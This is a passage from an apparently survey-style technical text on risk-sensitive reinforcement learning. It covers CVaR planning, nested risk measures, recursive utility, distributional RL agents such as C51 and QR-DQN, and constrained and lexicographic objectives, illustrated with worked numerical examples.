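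In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott showed how to maximise CVaR by dynamic programming on a larger state. Their method uses the earlier formula for CVaR at level τ, the highest value of c − E[(c − X)⁺]/τ over all targets c. Here (c − X)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return X falls below c, or zero if it doesn't. With c fixed, this is an expected utility. The maximum always occurs at one of the possible returns, which in the decision tree are 0, 3, 10 and 100:

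| c | Plan to take the 3 | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 |

The best entry is 5, so the method sets c to 10 (100 would work equally well) and takes the gamble. Evaluating the choice by itself now also favors the gamble, because with a target of 10, taking the 3 leaves a shortfall of 7, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 5.

Fixing c solves the independence problem but not the translation problem. If the agent had already collected 7, it would need only 3 more to reach its target. Taking the 3 would then leave no shortfall, while the gamble would leave an average shortfall of 1.5, so the agent should take the 3. The best action depends on the reward collected so far, so the state has to include that reward.

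With discounting, this running total must be rescaled, and it is then called the stock. The stock starts at 0, and a reward r changes it from s to (s + r)/γ. After h steps, the total return from the start equals γʰ times the sum of the stock and the return still to come. Adding the stock to the state also lets dynamic programming handle square-root utility, without a search over c.

The stock makes the problem larger. If each of 20 steps gives a reward of 0 or 1, there are at most 21 possible totals, but with irregular or discounted rewards the number can double at every step and pass a million. A program then has to round the totals or approximate the value function. It also has to repeat the calculation for every candidate c, and Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as needing much more computation in practice.

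Haskell's rule for merging histories can sometimes shrink the added state. Suppose c is 10 and rewards are never negative. A history whose rewards already total 10 or more can't end in a shortfall, so the rule merges all such histories. If rewards are whole numbers and undiscounted, the added state needs at most 11 values, however long the task lasts. Under some regularity conditions, planning with this smaller state gives a policy as good as any that uses the full history.

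His rule can still keep more information than an agent needs to choose its actions, because it merges histories that call for the same action only if they are also equally good. If the utility counts past reward, for example, the rule keeps histories with reward totals of 0 and 9 separate, even for an agent that maximises the mean total and has the same best next action after both.

The agent also has to stay committed to c. If it recalculates its CVaR at the choice, the best value of c is 3 and it takes the 3. To get the 5, it must keep a target that only made sense because it might have received 100. This is resolute choice, which gives up consequentialism. It is easy for a program that stores c, but a bank's risk committee that meets every quarter may struggle to justify a gamble on the basis of a profit the bank could have made but didn't.

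### Nested risk measures

A designer who wants each decision to make sense when the agent takes it can change the objective instead. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes. It applies a risk measure ρ at every step to the value of the next one:

R₁ + ρ(R₂ + ρ(R₃ + …)).

Each ρ uses the probabilities at that point in the task. The Bellman equation keeps its usual form, except that ρ replaces the average over next states, so the agent needs neither a stock nor a target.

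If ρ is CVaR at 50%, the agent takes the 3 in the decision tree, because the gamble is worth 0 at the choice. From the start, the plan to take the 3 is worth the CVaR of an even chance of 3 or 100, which is 3. The plan to gamble is worth the CVaR of an even chance of 0 or 100, which is 0. The agent therefore prefers the 3 both at the start and at the choice, but the plan to gamble, which scored 5 under ordinary CVaR, now scores 0.

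If a single draw produced 0, 10 or 100 with the same overall probabilities, the nested measure would apply ρ only once and give 5 again. The value therefore depends on how many stages the lottery has, which violates reduction of compound lotteries.

Nesting CVaR also makes caution accumulate across steps. Suppose an agent tosses ten fair coins in sequence, and each pays 0 or 1. The mean total is 5 and the ordinary CVaR at 50% is about 3.77. The nested version takes the worst half of each toss, so it values the whole sequence at 0, the worst possible total. A designer who picks 50% because it sounds moderate gets an agent that plans as if every coin will pay 0. The level has no simple meaning for the total return, and splitting the same task into shorter steps can change the agent's behaviour.

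*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that this dependence on timing is unavoidable for most risk measures. A risk measure is time consistent if today's value of a risk can be computed from tomorrow's value. The paper starts from Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem that a time-consistent measure that depends only on the final distribution must be exponential utility, with the mean and the worst case as limits. The original proof used an infinite horizon, but the new one needs only two periods. The new proof also assumes that adding a sure amount raises the value by the same amount, and that any possible loss affects the value.

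This is nearly the same list as Marthe and colleagues', from different assumptions. It includes the worst case because the proof doesn't require continuity.

Beiglböck and colleagues then let the value depend on when information arrives as well as on the final distribution, so a coin toss today and a coin toss tomorrow can have different values even if both pay out tomorrow. Under a mild regularity condition, the time-consistent measures are exactly the nested ones, and almost any risk measure can be used at each step.

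Time consistency is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds because it depends on the risk measure we use at the later stages, as Shapiro and Li (2026) point out in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. For a given policy that no other policy uniformly beats, they construct later risk measures that make it time consistent. Their construction considers only events where the policy does no worse than the alternative. In the decision tree, we could justify the gamble at the choice by considering only the case where it pays 10. This is formally consistent, but it gives an agent no independent reason to gamble, since we picked the measure to fit the plan.

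Even under a sensible measure, a plan can be optimal at the start and still include a clearly wrong choice later. Suppose a coin toss either gives 0 or leads to a choice between 3 and 1. A worst-case measure rates planning to take the 1 as highly as planning to take the 3, because both plans might return 0. Dynamic programming avoids this problem by optimizing the later choice separately, which selects the 3.

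Learning a nested objective from experience is harder than planning with it. A single observed outcome is an unbiased estimate of the mean, since draws from the gamble average 5. But the CVaR of a single draw is the draw itself, so averaging these values also gives 5, when the true CVaR is 0. One solution, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025), is to make the threshold c part of the action. The agent then chooses both what to do and which c to use, and a single observation gives an unbiased estimate for that pair.

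Their own method changes the risk measure. Translated from costs to rewards, it draws N possible next states, takes the worst, and averages the result over many such sets of draws. With N = 2, the gamble is worth 2.5, because the worse draw is 10 only when both draws are 10. This 2.5 is the gamble's exact value under a new risk measure, which ranks the gamble below the 3.

Ruszczyński and Zhang prove a bound on regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy during training. Up to logarithmic factors, it grows as

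d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K,

where d is the number of features that describe a state and action, H the number of steps and K the number of training episodes. The factor N^(H−1) is the problem. With N = 2, it is 512 for a 10-step task and more than 500,000 for a 20-step task. This is only an upper limit, and actual learning may go much better, but the guarantee is of little use for long tasks. The method also has to sample several next states from the same state, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible for a robot in an office.

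### Recursive utility

Economists had already given up reduction of compound lotteries for a different reason. Kreps and Porteus (1978) wanted to represent people who care when they learn something, even if the news can't affect what they do. In recursive utility, the value at time t is

Vₜ = W(cₜ, M(Vₜ₊₁)),

where cₜ is what the person consumes now, M turns the uncertain later value into a guaranteed equivalent, and W combines the present with the future. Nested risk measures have the same form, with W as addition. In Kreps and Porteus's theory, however, M comes from an expected utility, so preferences satisfy independence for lotteries that resolve at a single date. What they give up is the right to multiply probabilities across dates. Haskell's general version lets both W and M depend on the past.

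Suppose W is addition and M is the guaranteed equivalent under square-root utility. At the choice in the decision tree, the gamble is worth (½√10)² = 2.5, so the agent takes the 3. Evaluated from the start, taking the 3 is worth about 34.4 and gambling about 33.5, so the agent prefers the 3 there too.

The recursion also means the agent doesn't need to track a stock of the reward it has already collected. If a certain 9 comes before the choice between a guaranteed 5 and an even chance of 16 or nothing, the agent values the two options at 9 + 5 = 14 and 9 + 4 = 13. It takes the 5 however much it has already collected. An agent with square-root utility over the total would gamble after receiving the 9, so the designer has to decide which behavior she wants.

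If the agent has only the gamble, it would rather know the result early. If it tosses the coin before the 9 arrives, it faces an even chance of a total of 9 or 25, and M gives (½·3 + ½·5)² = 16. If it tosses the coin afterwards, the value is 13. The payments and their probabilities are the same, and the agent can't do anything with the information, yet it would give up some reward to have it sooner. People may have good reasons to want early news, such as making other plans. A machine whose other plans are all in the model gains nothing by giving up that reward.

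Epstein and Zin (1989) gave the version that economists use most:

Vₜ = [(1−β)cₜ^ρ + β(E[Vₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ).

Here β is the weight on the future, α controls the person's attitude to risk, and ρ controls how willing they are to trade consumption now for consumption later. Ordinary discounted expected utility requires α = ρ, so a person who strongly dislikes risk must also strongly dislike uneven consumption over time. Separating the two parameters is useful, but whenever they differ, the person cares about when news arrives. They prefer early news if α is smaller than ρ.

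The algorithms of Thoppe and colleagues also learn a recursive utility, though their paper describes it as something else. They use a recursion that Porteus proposed in 1975:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) − (γ/θ) log Σ p(x′ | x, a) · exp(−θ · max Q(x′, a′)).

The parameter θ is the same at every step, so the best policy under the recursion is stationary. Thoppe and colleagues state that the recursion's solution gives the exponential utility of the discounted return, and that one stationary policy is best by this measure from every starting state. Neither statement is true in general. We saw that with λ = −0.2 and γ = 0.9, the best plan by this measure takes the 3 if the choice is immediate and gambles if it is two steps away, so no single stationary policy is best from both starting points. The recursion's policy takes the 3 in both cases. One of the two inequalities in their proof does not follow from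 Jensen's inequality, which they use to derive it. The recursion and the exponential utility of the discounted return agree when all the risk is in the first transition, as in their example of taking a risk once and then playing safe.

Their convergence results are still useful to a designer who wants the recursive objective itself. It is more cautious about distant risks than the exponential utility of the discounted return, and it needs no clock or stock. It is hard to learn because the average is inside a logarithm, and the logarithm of one observation is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the average. One of their algorithms therefore keeps two tables. The first estimates the average and changes quickly, and the second uses the logarithm of that estimate to update Q more slowly. If the learner can sample states and actions independently, the error after n updates can shrink at close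 to 1/√n, the usual rate for averaging noisy data.

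## Does distributional reinforcement learning abandon expected utility?

Ordinary reinforcement learning stores one number for each state and action, the mean return, while distributional reinforcement learning stores the whole distribution of returns. Most distributional agents still choose the action with the highest mean, so their objective is the standard one and satisfies independence. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two actions can have the same mean and very different risks. An agent that knows both distributions could rank them by CVaR or any other risk functional, and so could depart from expected utility.

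### Learning a distribution

Let Z(x, a) be the random return that follows action a in state x. The distributional Bellman equation states that

Z(x, a) has the same distribution as R(x, a) + γZ(X′, A′).

The right-hand side is random because the reward R, the next state-action pair (X′, A′), and the return from that pair can all vary. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

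A program can't store an arbitrary distribution, so it has to approximate. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* introduced C51, an agent that does this with 51 fixed returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. Its neural network outputs a probability for each return.

A grid with only three returns, 0, 5 and 10, is enough to show an update. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the best next action is an even gamble between 0 and 10. The two possible returns are now 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The 10 is on the grid, but the 1 is a fifth of the way from 0 to 5. C51 gives four-fifths of its probability to 0 and one-fifth to 5:

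| Return | Exact target | Target on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | – |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network then adjusts its probabilities towards 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, using the same loss as an image classifier. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that a sample-based version of this method converges.

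Both columns have a mean of 5.5. Splitting a return between its neighbouring grid points keeps the mean the same unless the return is beyond the ends of the grid, but it changes the risk. In the example, CVaR at 40% is 1 for the exact target and 0 on the grid.

QR-DQN, which Will Dabney and colleagues published in 2018, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With four returns, each has probability 1/4, and the network estimates the quantiles at levels 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. In the example these are 1, 1, 10 and 10, which is exactly right. To learn the quantile at level τ, the agent pays a penalty of τ for each unit by which a target exceeds its estimate, and 1−τ for each unit by which a target falls short. At level 1/8, overestimating costs seven times as much as underestimating, so the estimate settles where one target in eight is below it. (*Optimizing Return Distributions with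 Distributional Dynamic Programming* prints the two weights the other way round. This would only make the network list its quantiles in reverse order, because the levels are symmetric around 1/2.)

This method doesn't require the range of returns to be known in advance, but its estimate of the mean can be wrong. If the return is 10 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, all four quantiles are 0, so the estimated mean is 0 when the true mean is 1. More quantiles make the error smaller.

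Implicit quantile networks (IQN), also from 2018, take the level τ as an input and can estimate any quantile. The network multiplies an encoding of the state by an encoding of τ, then computes a value for each action (summarised in Guo, 2022, *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning*). Averaging over levels drawn evenly between 0 and 1 gives the mean, while drawing them only between 0 and 0.25 gives CVaR at 25%.

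### The agent still acts on the mean

C51 learns the distribution of returns but picks the action with the highest mean, apart from occasional random exploration. The C51 paper leaves other uses of the distribution to future work. Given a choice between a guaranteed return of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 10, C51 takes the gamble, because its mean is 5. C51's choice stays the same if we mix both options with a third lottery in the same proportion.

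Recent systems work the same way. *Value as Memory* (2026) trains robots with a network that predicts a probability distribution over task progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then reduces this distribution to its mean, which it uses to estimate how much better an action turned out than expected.

Because only the mean matters to such an agent, its learned distributions may never settle. For a fixed policy, each update shrinks the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions by at least a factor of γ. This is the average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee fails when the agent also improves its policy. Suppose one action gives 0 for certain and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so both are optimal, and a tie-breaking rule can switch between them after every update. The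 learned distribution then alternates forever, even though its mean is always correct.

### Why does learning the distribution help?

In 2017, C51 set records on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games. Its mean score was 701% of a human baseline, compared with 228% for DQN, the standard agent it was built on, and 592% for the best comparable agent. Its median score was 178%, compared with 79% for DQN and 172% for the best comparable agent, so its lead over that agent was small in a typical game. The paper first reported a mean of 1,010%, but corrected it because episodes of one game, Atlantis, had run past the usual 30-minute limit.

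These scores are outdated as a measure of what agents can do, but they are still puzzling, because it isn't obvious why an agent that acts on the mean should gain anything by learning more than the mean. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) pointed out that nearly all the experiments supporting the distributional approach used deep neural networks, and that nobody knew whether it would help on simpler tasks.

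The worked update suggests that they often can't. Suppose an agent keeps its probabilities in a table and moves them a tenth of the way towards each target. The grid preserves the target's mean, so the agent's mean also moves a tenth of the way towards 5.5. An agent that stored only the mean would make the same change. If the two agents start with the same means, break ties the same way and never go beyond the ends of the grid, they always choose the same actions. Any advantage must come from how the agent approximates, for example how a neural network learns.

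*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* suggests several reasons why learning the distribution may help. In Space Invaders, the network gives losing and surviving separate probabilities, whereas an ordinary agent would average their returns into one that never occurs. The network may also learn more about the game by predicting many probabilities than by predicting one number. The loss may simply be easier to minimise, but *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concluded that this can't be the whole explanation. The guarantee it derived for a distributional method was also worse than the one for learning only the mean.

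The question is still open. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) says the shrinking Wasserstein distance ensures stable convergence, but that argument applies only to a fixed policy.

### Which statistics can a recursion compute?

A designer who wants to know more than the mean may not need the whole distribution. In 2019 Mark Rowland and co-authors introduced Bellman closedness. A set of statistics is Bellman closed if we can always compute its values at one step from the reward and its values at the next step. The mean is closed by itself. The variance isn't, but the mean and variance are closed together.

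For expected utilities without discounting, Marthe and colleagues report a complete answer. The only closed families consist of the expected values of

x^ℓ · exp(λx), for ℓ = 0, 1, …, L,

where x is the return. With λ = 0 these are the mean, the mean square and so on, and with L = 0 the family is the exponential utility. A reward r turns x·exp(λx) into exp(λr)·[r·exp(λx) + x·exp(λx)], which uses only members of the same family.

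Quantiles and CVaR don't belong to any known closed set. Suppose a fair coin leads to one of two states, and the return from heads is always 3. The return from tails is either 0 for certain or an even gamble between 0 and 10:

| Return from tails | Median after tails | CVaR at 50% after tails | Median before the toss | CVaR at 50% before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
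| 0 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

(When two values could serve as the median, the table uses the lower one.) Both rows have the same statistics after the toss but different statistics before it, so no formula can compute the earlier statistics from the later ones.

Storing an approximate distribution helps here. Marthe and colleagues show that with N quantiles, H steps and returns in a range of width Δ, the Wasserstein error is at most HΔ/(2N). They tested this on a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1, using 1,000 quantiles. The bound was 2.45, and the actual error was about half that. For CVaR at level τ, the bound is HΔ/(2Nτ), which is ten times as large when τ is 10%. The guarantee is therefore weaker for objectives that focus on rarer bad outcomes, which a cautious designer cares about most.

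Maximising a statistic is harder than computing it. Exact backward planning on the original states works only for the mean and exponential utilities.

### Choosing actions by CVaR

Agents depart from expected utility when they rank actions by a risk functional of the learned distributions. IQN makes this easy because the designer only has to change which quantile levels the agent samples. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) describes how robotics researchers have used distributional methods of this kind for grasping and navigation.

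For CVaR, the usual rule replaces the highest mean with the highest CVaR everywhere, including in the update:

A′ = the action a′ with the highest CVaR of Z(X′, a′).

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that in general this maximises neither the CVaR of the total return from the start nor the nested CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step.

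We can turn their counterexamples into a game with two fair coins. The agent receives 0 if both land tails and 1 otherwise, and it uses CVaR at 40%. In one version, it can take a certain 0.01 instead of playing. In another, it can take the 0.01 only after the first coin lands tails.

Before the first toss, the game has a 25% chance of paying 0, so the worst 40% of cases average 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. After one tails, the chance of 0 is 50% and the CVaR is 0. The three approaches then choose as follows:

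| When the 0.01 is available | Usual rule | Best CVaR from the start | Best nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | Play | Play | Take 0.01 |
| After the first tails | Take 0.01 | Play on | Take 0.01 |

The usual rule differs from nested CVaR in the first row and from the CVaR of the total in the second, where it gets a CVaR of 0.01 although 0.375 was available.

Reduction, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply independence. The usual rule satisfies the first two but not independence, so it must violate dynamic consistency. An agent following this rule behaves like someone who knows she will take the 0.01 after tails and can't commit to doing otherwise.

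*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) applies Lim and Malik's criticism to a series of methods from 2018 to 2024. It adds that most methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning values first, consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, and such policies can't always achieve the best CVaR.

Lim and Malik have the agent track a target return, as Bäuerle and Ott's method does, and pick the action that falls short of it by the least on average. The agent sets the target to the 40% quantile of its total return, which is 1 for the plan to keep playing. After one tails, the target is still 1. Playing on has an average shortfall of 0.5 and taking the 0.01 has a shortfall of 0.99, so the agent plays on.

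To save memory and data, their method stores one distribution per state and action, whatever the target. This is guaranteed to be enough only when the best policy depends on the state alone. They observed convergence on simple problems but did not prove it in general. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) notes that little is known about how the rule behaves before it reaches the best policy.

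### Planning with distributions and a stock

A more thorough remedy is to store a separate distribution for every combination of state and stock, where the stock is the rescaled total of past rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* develops the theory of this method. Let K be the designer's risk functional, c the stock and G the return still to come. At each state and stock, the planner picks the action that maximizes K(c + G).

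Because the planner always adds the stock, it compares totals, and the ranking no longer has to stay the same when we add a constant to every return. Three other conditions matter:

- **Indifference to mixtures.** Suppose K ranks one lottery at least as high as another at every state and stock. If chance then picks the state and stock, K must rank the first mixture at least as high as the second.
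- **Indifference to γ.** If K ranks A at least as high as B, it must still do so after we multiply all their returns by γ.
- **Lipschitz continuity.** There is a constant L such that moving probability by an average distance d changes K by at most L·d.

Backward planning requires indifference to mixtures, with or without a stock. This condition is a weaker form of the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option can turn a preference between them into a tie but cannot reverse it. Every expected utility satisfies this condition.

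An expected utility with utility function f satisfies indifference to γ if and only if, for some α,

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1−α)f(0) for every x.

The functions x, −|x|, −x² and min(x, 0) pass this test. The exponential fails, so an agent that applies exponential utility to a discounted return needs a different λ at each step.

When a task has a fixed number of steps, indifference to mixtures and indifference to γ are enough for the method to find an optimal policy. Without discounting, γ is 1 and indifference to γ holds trivially, so the method can optimise any expected utility.

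Both conditions are also necessary. If K violates indifference to mixtures, planning can fail as it did in the CVaR decision tree, even if the planner starts with the exact return distributions of the best plan. When the planner re-examines each state, it switches to the action that K ranks highest there, which makes the overall plan worse. If K violates indifference to γ, planning can fail in the same way in a task with one empty step before the choice, because the delay multiplies the returns by γ and reverses the preference.

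For tasks that never end, the first two conditions are not enough. Suppose an agent can either work for a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 0 at every step, and its objective is the probability that its discounted return is above 0. Always working is optimal, but waiting one step and then working forever also gives a positive return, so waiting never looks worse than working. A planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting will wait forever and get 0. The objective satisfies both conditions but jumps at 0, and Lipschitz continuity rules out such jumps. If the objective is Lipschitz continuous, the method's shortfall after n rounds of planning is at most Lγⁿ times a measure of the initial guess's error, where L is the Lipschitz constant and γ is the discount factor.

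### Does this allow objectives that break the axiom?

Under discounting, the paper's guarantees cover only expected utilities. It proves that any K that is Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. This is slightly too strong as stated, because the hyperbolic tangent of the mean satisfies both conditions but isn't the expected value of any function of the return. The theorem does hold for rankings, though, and this function ranks lotteries in the same order as the mean.

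CVaR is Lipschitz, so it must fail indifference to mixtures, and the planner can't use it as K. The planner can still maximise CVaR by Bäuerle and Ott's method of searching for the best target. Matching a desired distribution of returns as closely as possible also fails indifference to mixtures. If the desired distribution is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, a certain 0 and a certain 1 are equally far from it, but an even mixture of the two matches it perfectly. The mother with one treat and two children also preferred a mixture to either certain outcome.

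For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the paper gives one objective that the planner can optimise but that isn't an expected utility. It scores 1 if the return is certain to be nonnegative and 0 otherwise, so a certain return of 1 is better than a certain return of −1. But if we mix each half-and-half with a certain return of −1, both mixtures score 0, and the strict preference becomes a tie. This violates independence but not indifference to mixtures.

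The example is weaker as an argument for storing distributions, because a planner could solve the same task by recording a yes or no for each pair of state and stock. It would mark a pair yes if some action leads only to pairs marked yes. The task requires a recursion that takes the worst case instead of the average.

For expected utilities, the designer can often dispense with distributions altogether. If f passes the test for indifference to γ, and the resulting rewards have bounded averages, an ordinary agent that observes the stock can maximise the sum of the rewards

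αf(c′) − f(c) + (1−α)f(0),

discounted by α, where c and c′ are the stock before and after the step. Suppose a robot should collect exactly three apples, with no discounting. Start the stock at −3, add 1 for each apple and let f(x) = −|x|. The formula then gives a reward of 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for each one after that. The paper proves that no such reward exists for an objective that isn't an expected utility or isn't indifferent to γ.

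For discounted tasks that never end, the paper leaves open whether the method can optimise any objective that isn't an expected utility, whether a best return distribution always exists, and whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary. For −x², which is continuous but not Lipschitz, the paper finds a problem with evaluating policies but no case where planning fails.

### One agent, many targets

The paper tests these ideas with an agent called DηN, which is QR-DQN with the stock as an extra input. DηN picks the action with the highest expected value of f(c + G), so it can only maximise expected utilities. A designer can change its target after training by changing the initial stock.

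The first tests used a deterministic 4×4 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, a discount factor of 0.997 and f(x) = −|x|. They included 30 separate training runs, and each trained agent then ran for 200 episodes per target. The next test used the same objective in the Atari game Pong, with 12 training runs. The agent had to reach a particular discounted score instead of winning by as many points as possible, so it might have to lose points deliberately.

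| Task | Target | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 | 6.95 | 0.05 |
| Grid | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Grid | −2 | −1.85 | 0.15 |
| Grid | −8 | −7.87 | 0.13 |
| Pong | 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| Pong | 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| Pong | 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Pong | −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

In a variant of the grid with no negative reward and a discount factor of 1/2, the agent achieved target returns of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.06 almost exactly by choosing when to collect the reward.

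Another grid experiment tested CVaR. A safe corner gives a reward of 1. A risky corner gives 3, but to reach it the agent has to cross a cell that gives a penalty of 2 half the time. The agent mostly chose the safe corner at low CVaR levels and chose the risky one more often at higher levels. This is the predicted behaviour, but the example makes a weak case for CVaR. Before discounting, the risky route returns 3 or 1, so it is never worse than the safe route. The safe route has the better worst case, by about 0.006, only because the penalty comes one step before the reward of 3 and is discounted less. Choosing the safe route for that gain lowers the mean return by about 1.

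In a grid for risk-seeking agents, the agent maximised the average return in the best 1% of cases, so it headed down a column where each cell gives a reward of 1.5 half the time. Once a cell failed to give that reward, the agent could no longer reach its target return. Every action then had the same expected utility, and the agent moved at random, although it could still have collected some reward. The paper calculates that this should lead to a return of 0 in about 3% of episodes, and it observed the same rate.

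Pong required two changes to the training. The agent needed practice with many different stocks, but a single game produces only a few. Since the stock doesn't affect how the ball moves, the first change replaced the initial stock in each recorded sequence of play with a random one and recalculated the later ones. The agent didn't learn to hit its targets without this step. The second change cut episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because discounting leaves the agent little control over its score later in the game. A point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted score by only 0.32, and after a minute by 0.07. The paper attributes the agent's failure at a target of 4 to a shortage of useful training data for high scores.

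## What happens with hard constraints, strict priorities and missing comparisons?

Every objective so far has given each policy a single score. Designers also state goals as limits (as many deliveries as possible, but only so much damage) or as priorities (safety before everything else). Sometimes they want two things and can't say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Each of these goals violates at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but they don't all violate the same one.

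### Limits on averages

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent has at least two reward functions. It maximises the expected total of the first, r₁, while keeping the expected total of the second, r₂, at or above a limit. Suppose r₁ counts deliveries and r₂ is a safety score whose expected total must be at least 0. Any policy that meets this limit ranks above any that breaks it, regardless of how many deliveries each makes.

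Write each outcome as (r₁, r₂). Let A give (0, 0) for certain, let B give (1, −1), and let C give (0, 1):

| Lottery | Average r₁ | Average r₂ | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | no |
| Half A, half C | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

A is preferred to B, but mixing each with C in the same proportion reverses the preference, so independence fails. B alone falls short of the required safety level, but C exceeds it by enough that the mixture of B and C meets it.

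Continuity fails too. The outcome (1, 0) is better than (0, 0), which is better than (0, −1). Continuity requires some gamble between (1, 0) and (0, −1) to be exactly as good as (0, 0). But any gamble with a chance of (0, −1) has a negative average safety score, which makes it worse than (0, 0). Without that chance, the gamble always gives (1, 0), which is better than (0, 0).

Bowling and colleagues draw the same two conclusions from a small environment with four histories, but their printed examples contradict each other. The first works only if the history they call RR is safer than the limit requires, while the second treats RR as breaking the limit. The second example also involves finding a mixture of the middle and worst options that matches the best one, which continuity never requires. Their conclusions are still correct, as the numbers above show.

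A limit on an average can also force the agent to randomise. If the only options are B, which breaks the limit, and C, which delivers nothing, the best policy chooses between them with a fair coin. This gives half a delivery on average and just meets the limit. No weighted reward r₁ + w·r₂ makes this the only best policy. With w below ½ the agent always picks B, with w above ½ it always picks C, and at exactly ½ every policy is equally good, including always picking B.

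As with CVaR, the best plan at the start can differ from what the agent would choose later. Suppose chance leads either to C or to a choice between A and B. The best plan from the start is to take B, but an agent that applies the limit afresh when it reaches the choice takes A. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one stationary policy is best from every starting state, but Shakerinava and colleagues point out that in a constrained one, the best stationary policy can depend on where the agent is likely to start.

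Under a limit on an average, a very safe day can offset a dangerous one, so an operator should check that she means to limit the average.

### Strict priorities

If no other gain can make up for an accident, avoiding accidents is a strict priority. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that, without assuming continuity, a ranking that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence still has an expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers. The first entry that differs between two lists decides which ranks higher, as with letters in a dictionary, so such a ranking is called lexicographic.

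Hausner's theorem doesn't tell us how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two entries are enough. They assume one outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. They call this axiom Safety First, and they keep continuity among the safe lotteries. A lottery with accident probability q, and an expected utility of m if there is no accident, then has the utility

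(−q, (1−q)·m).

Suppose a delivery robot gives safety strict priority over deliveries. It can take a main road, where it would make 100 deliveries with an accident risk of 0.0010, or a back road, where it would make one delivery with a risk of 0.0009. It takes the back road. If the risks were equal, it would take the main road.

A large penalty can often lead to the same choice. With a penalty of one million per accident, the robot also picks the back road. But it would accept an extra one-in-a-billion risk of an accident for one more delivery, since that risk lowers its expected return by only 0.001, while the lexicographic robot would refuse. In any one environment with finitely many policies to compare, a large enough penalty selects the lexicographic choice, but no single penalty is large enough for all environments. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be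 enough when the environment is known and fixed.

They also extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. With memorylessness, the requirement that the past never changes which future is better, the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ).

This looks like the scalar formula, but r(e) is now a list and Γ(e) is a matrix. Its entries above the diagonal are zero, so lower priorities never affect higher ones. In the two-level case, the first entry of the new utility is u₁(τ) and the second is

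(1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ).

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence, τ, is safe. If the robot receives a reward of 5 now and then faces a 10% risk of an accident, with a later return of 10 if it avoids one, τ has utility (−0.1, 9). With γ = 1, the whole sequence has utility (−0.1, 13.5), where 13.5 = 0.9 × (5 + 10). Reward earned before an accident does not count, because all unsafe histories are equally bad.

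The theorem for sequences is slightly too strong as printed. It guarantees a finite list of priorities, which is correct when there are finitely many outcomes but can fail when sequences have no maximum length. For example, an agent could compare average rewards at the first step, break ties by the second step, then by the third, and so on. This agent satisfies every condition of the theorem but needs a new level of priority for each step.

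A lexicographic agent satisfies the independence axiom, so it retains most of the properties that make planning easy. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that one deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, as in the scalar case. Their proof assumes that every level discounts the future, but the safety level in their two-level model doesn't, so the result doesn't cover that model in tasks that never end. When the number of steps is fixed, the usual method of planning backward from the last step works.

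In practice, the second level may almost never matter, because two real courses of action rarely have exactly the same risk, and a robot that estimates risk from data will almost never find a tie. It would give up any number of deliveries for even a tiny reduction in estimated risk. Some algorithms allow each objective a little slack, so they choose by reward among policies with nearly the lowest risk. But this slack sets a limit on risk again, which violates the independence axiom.

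### Combining several objectives

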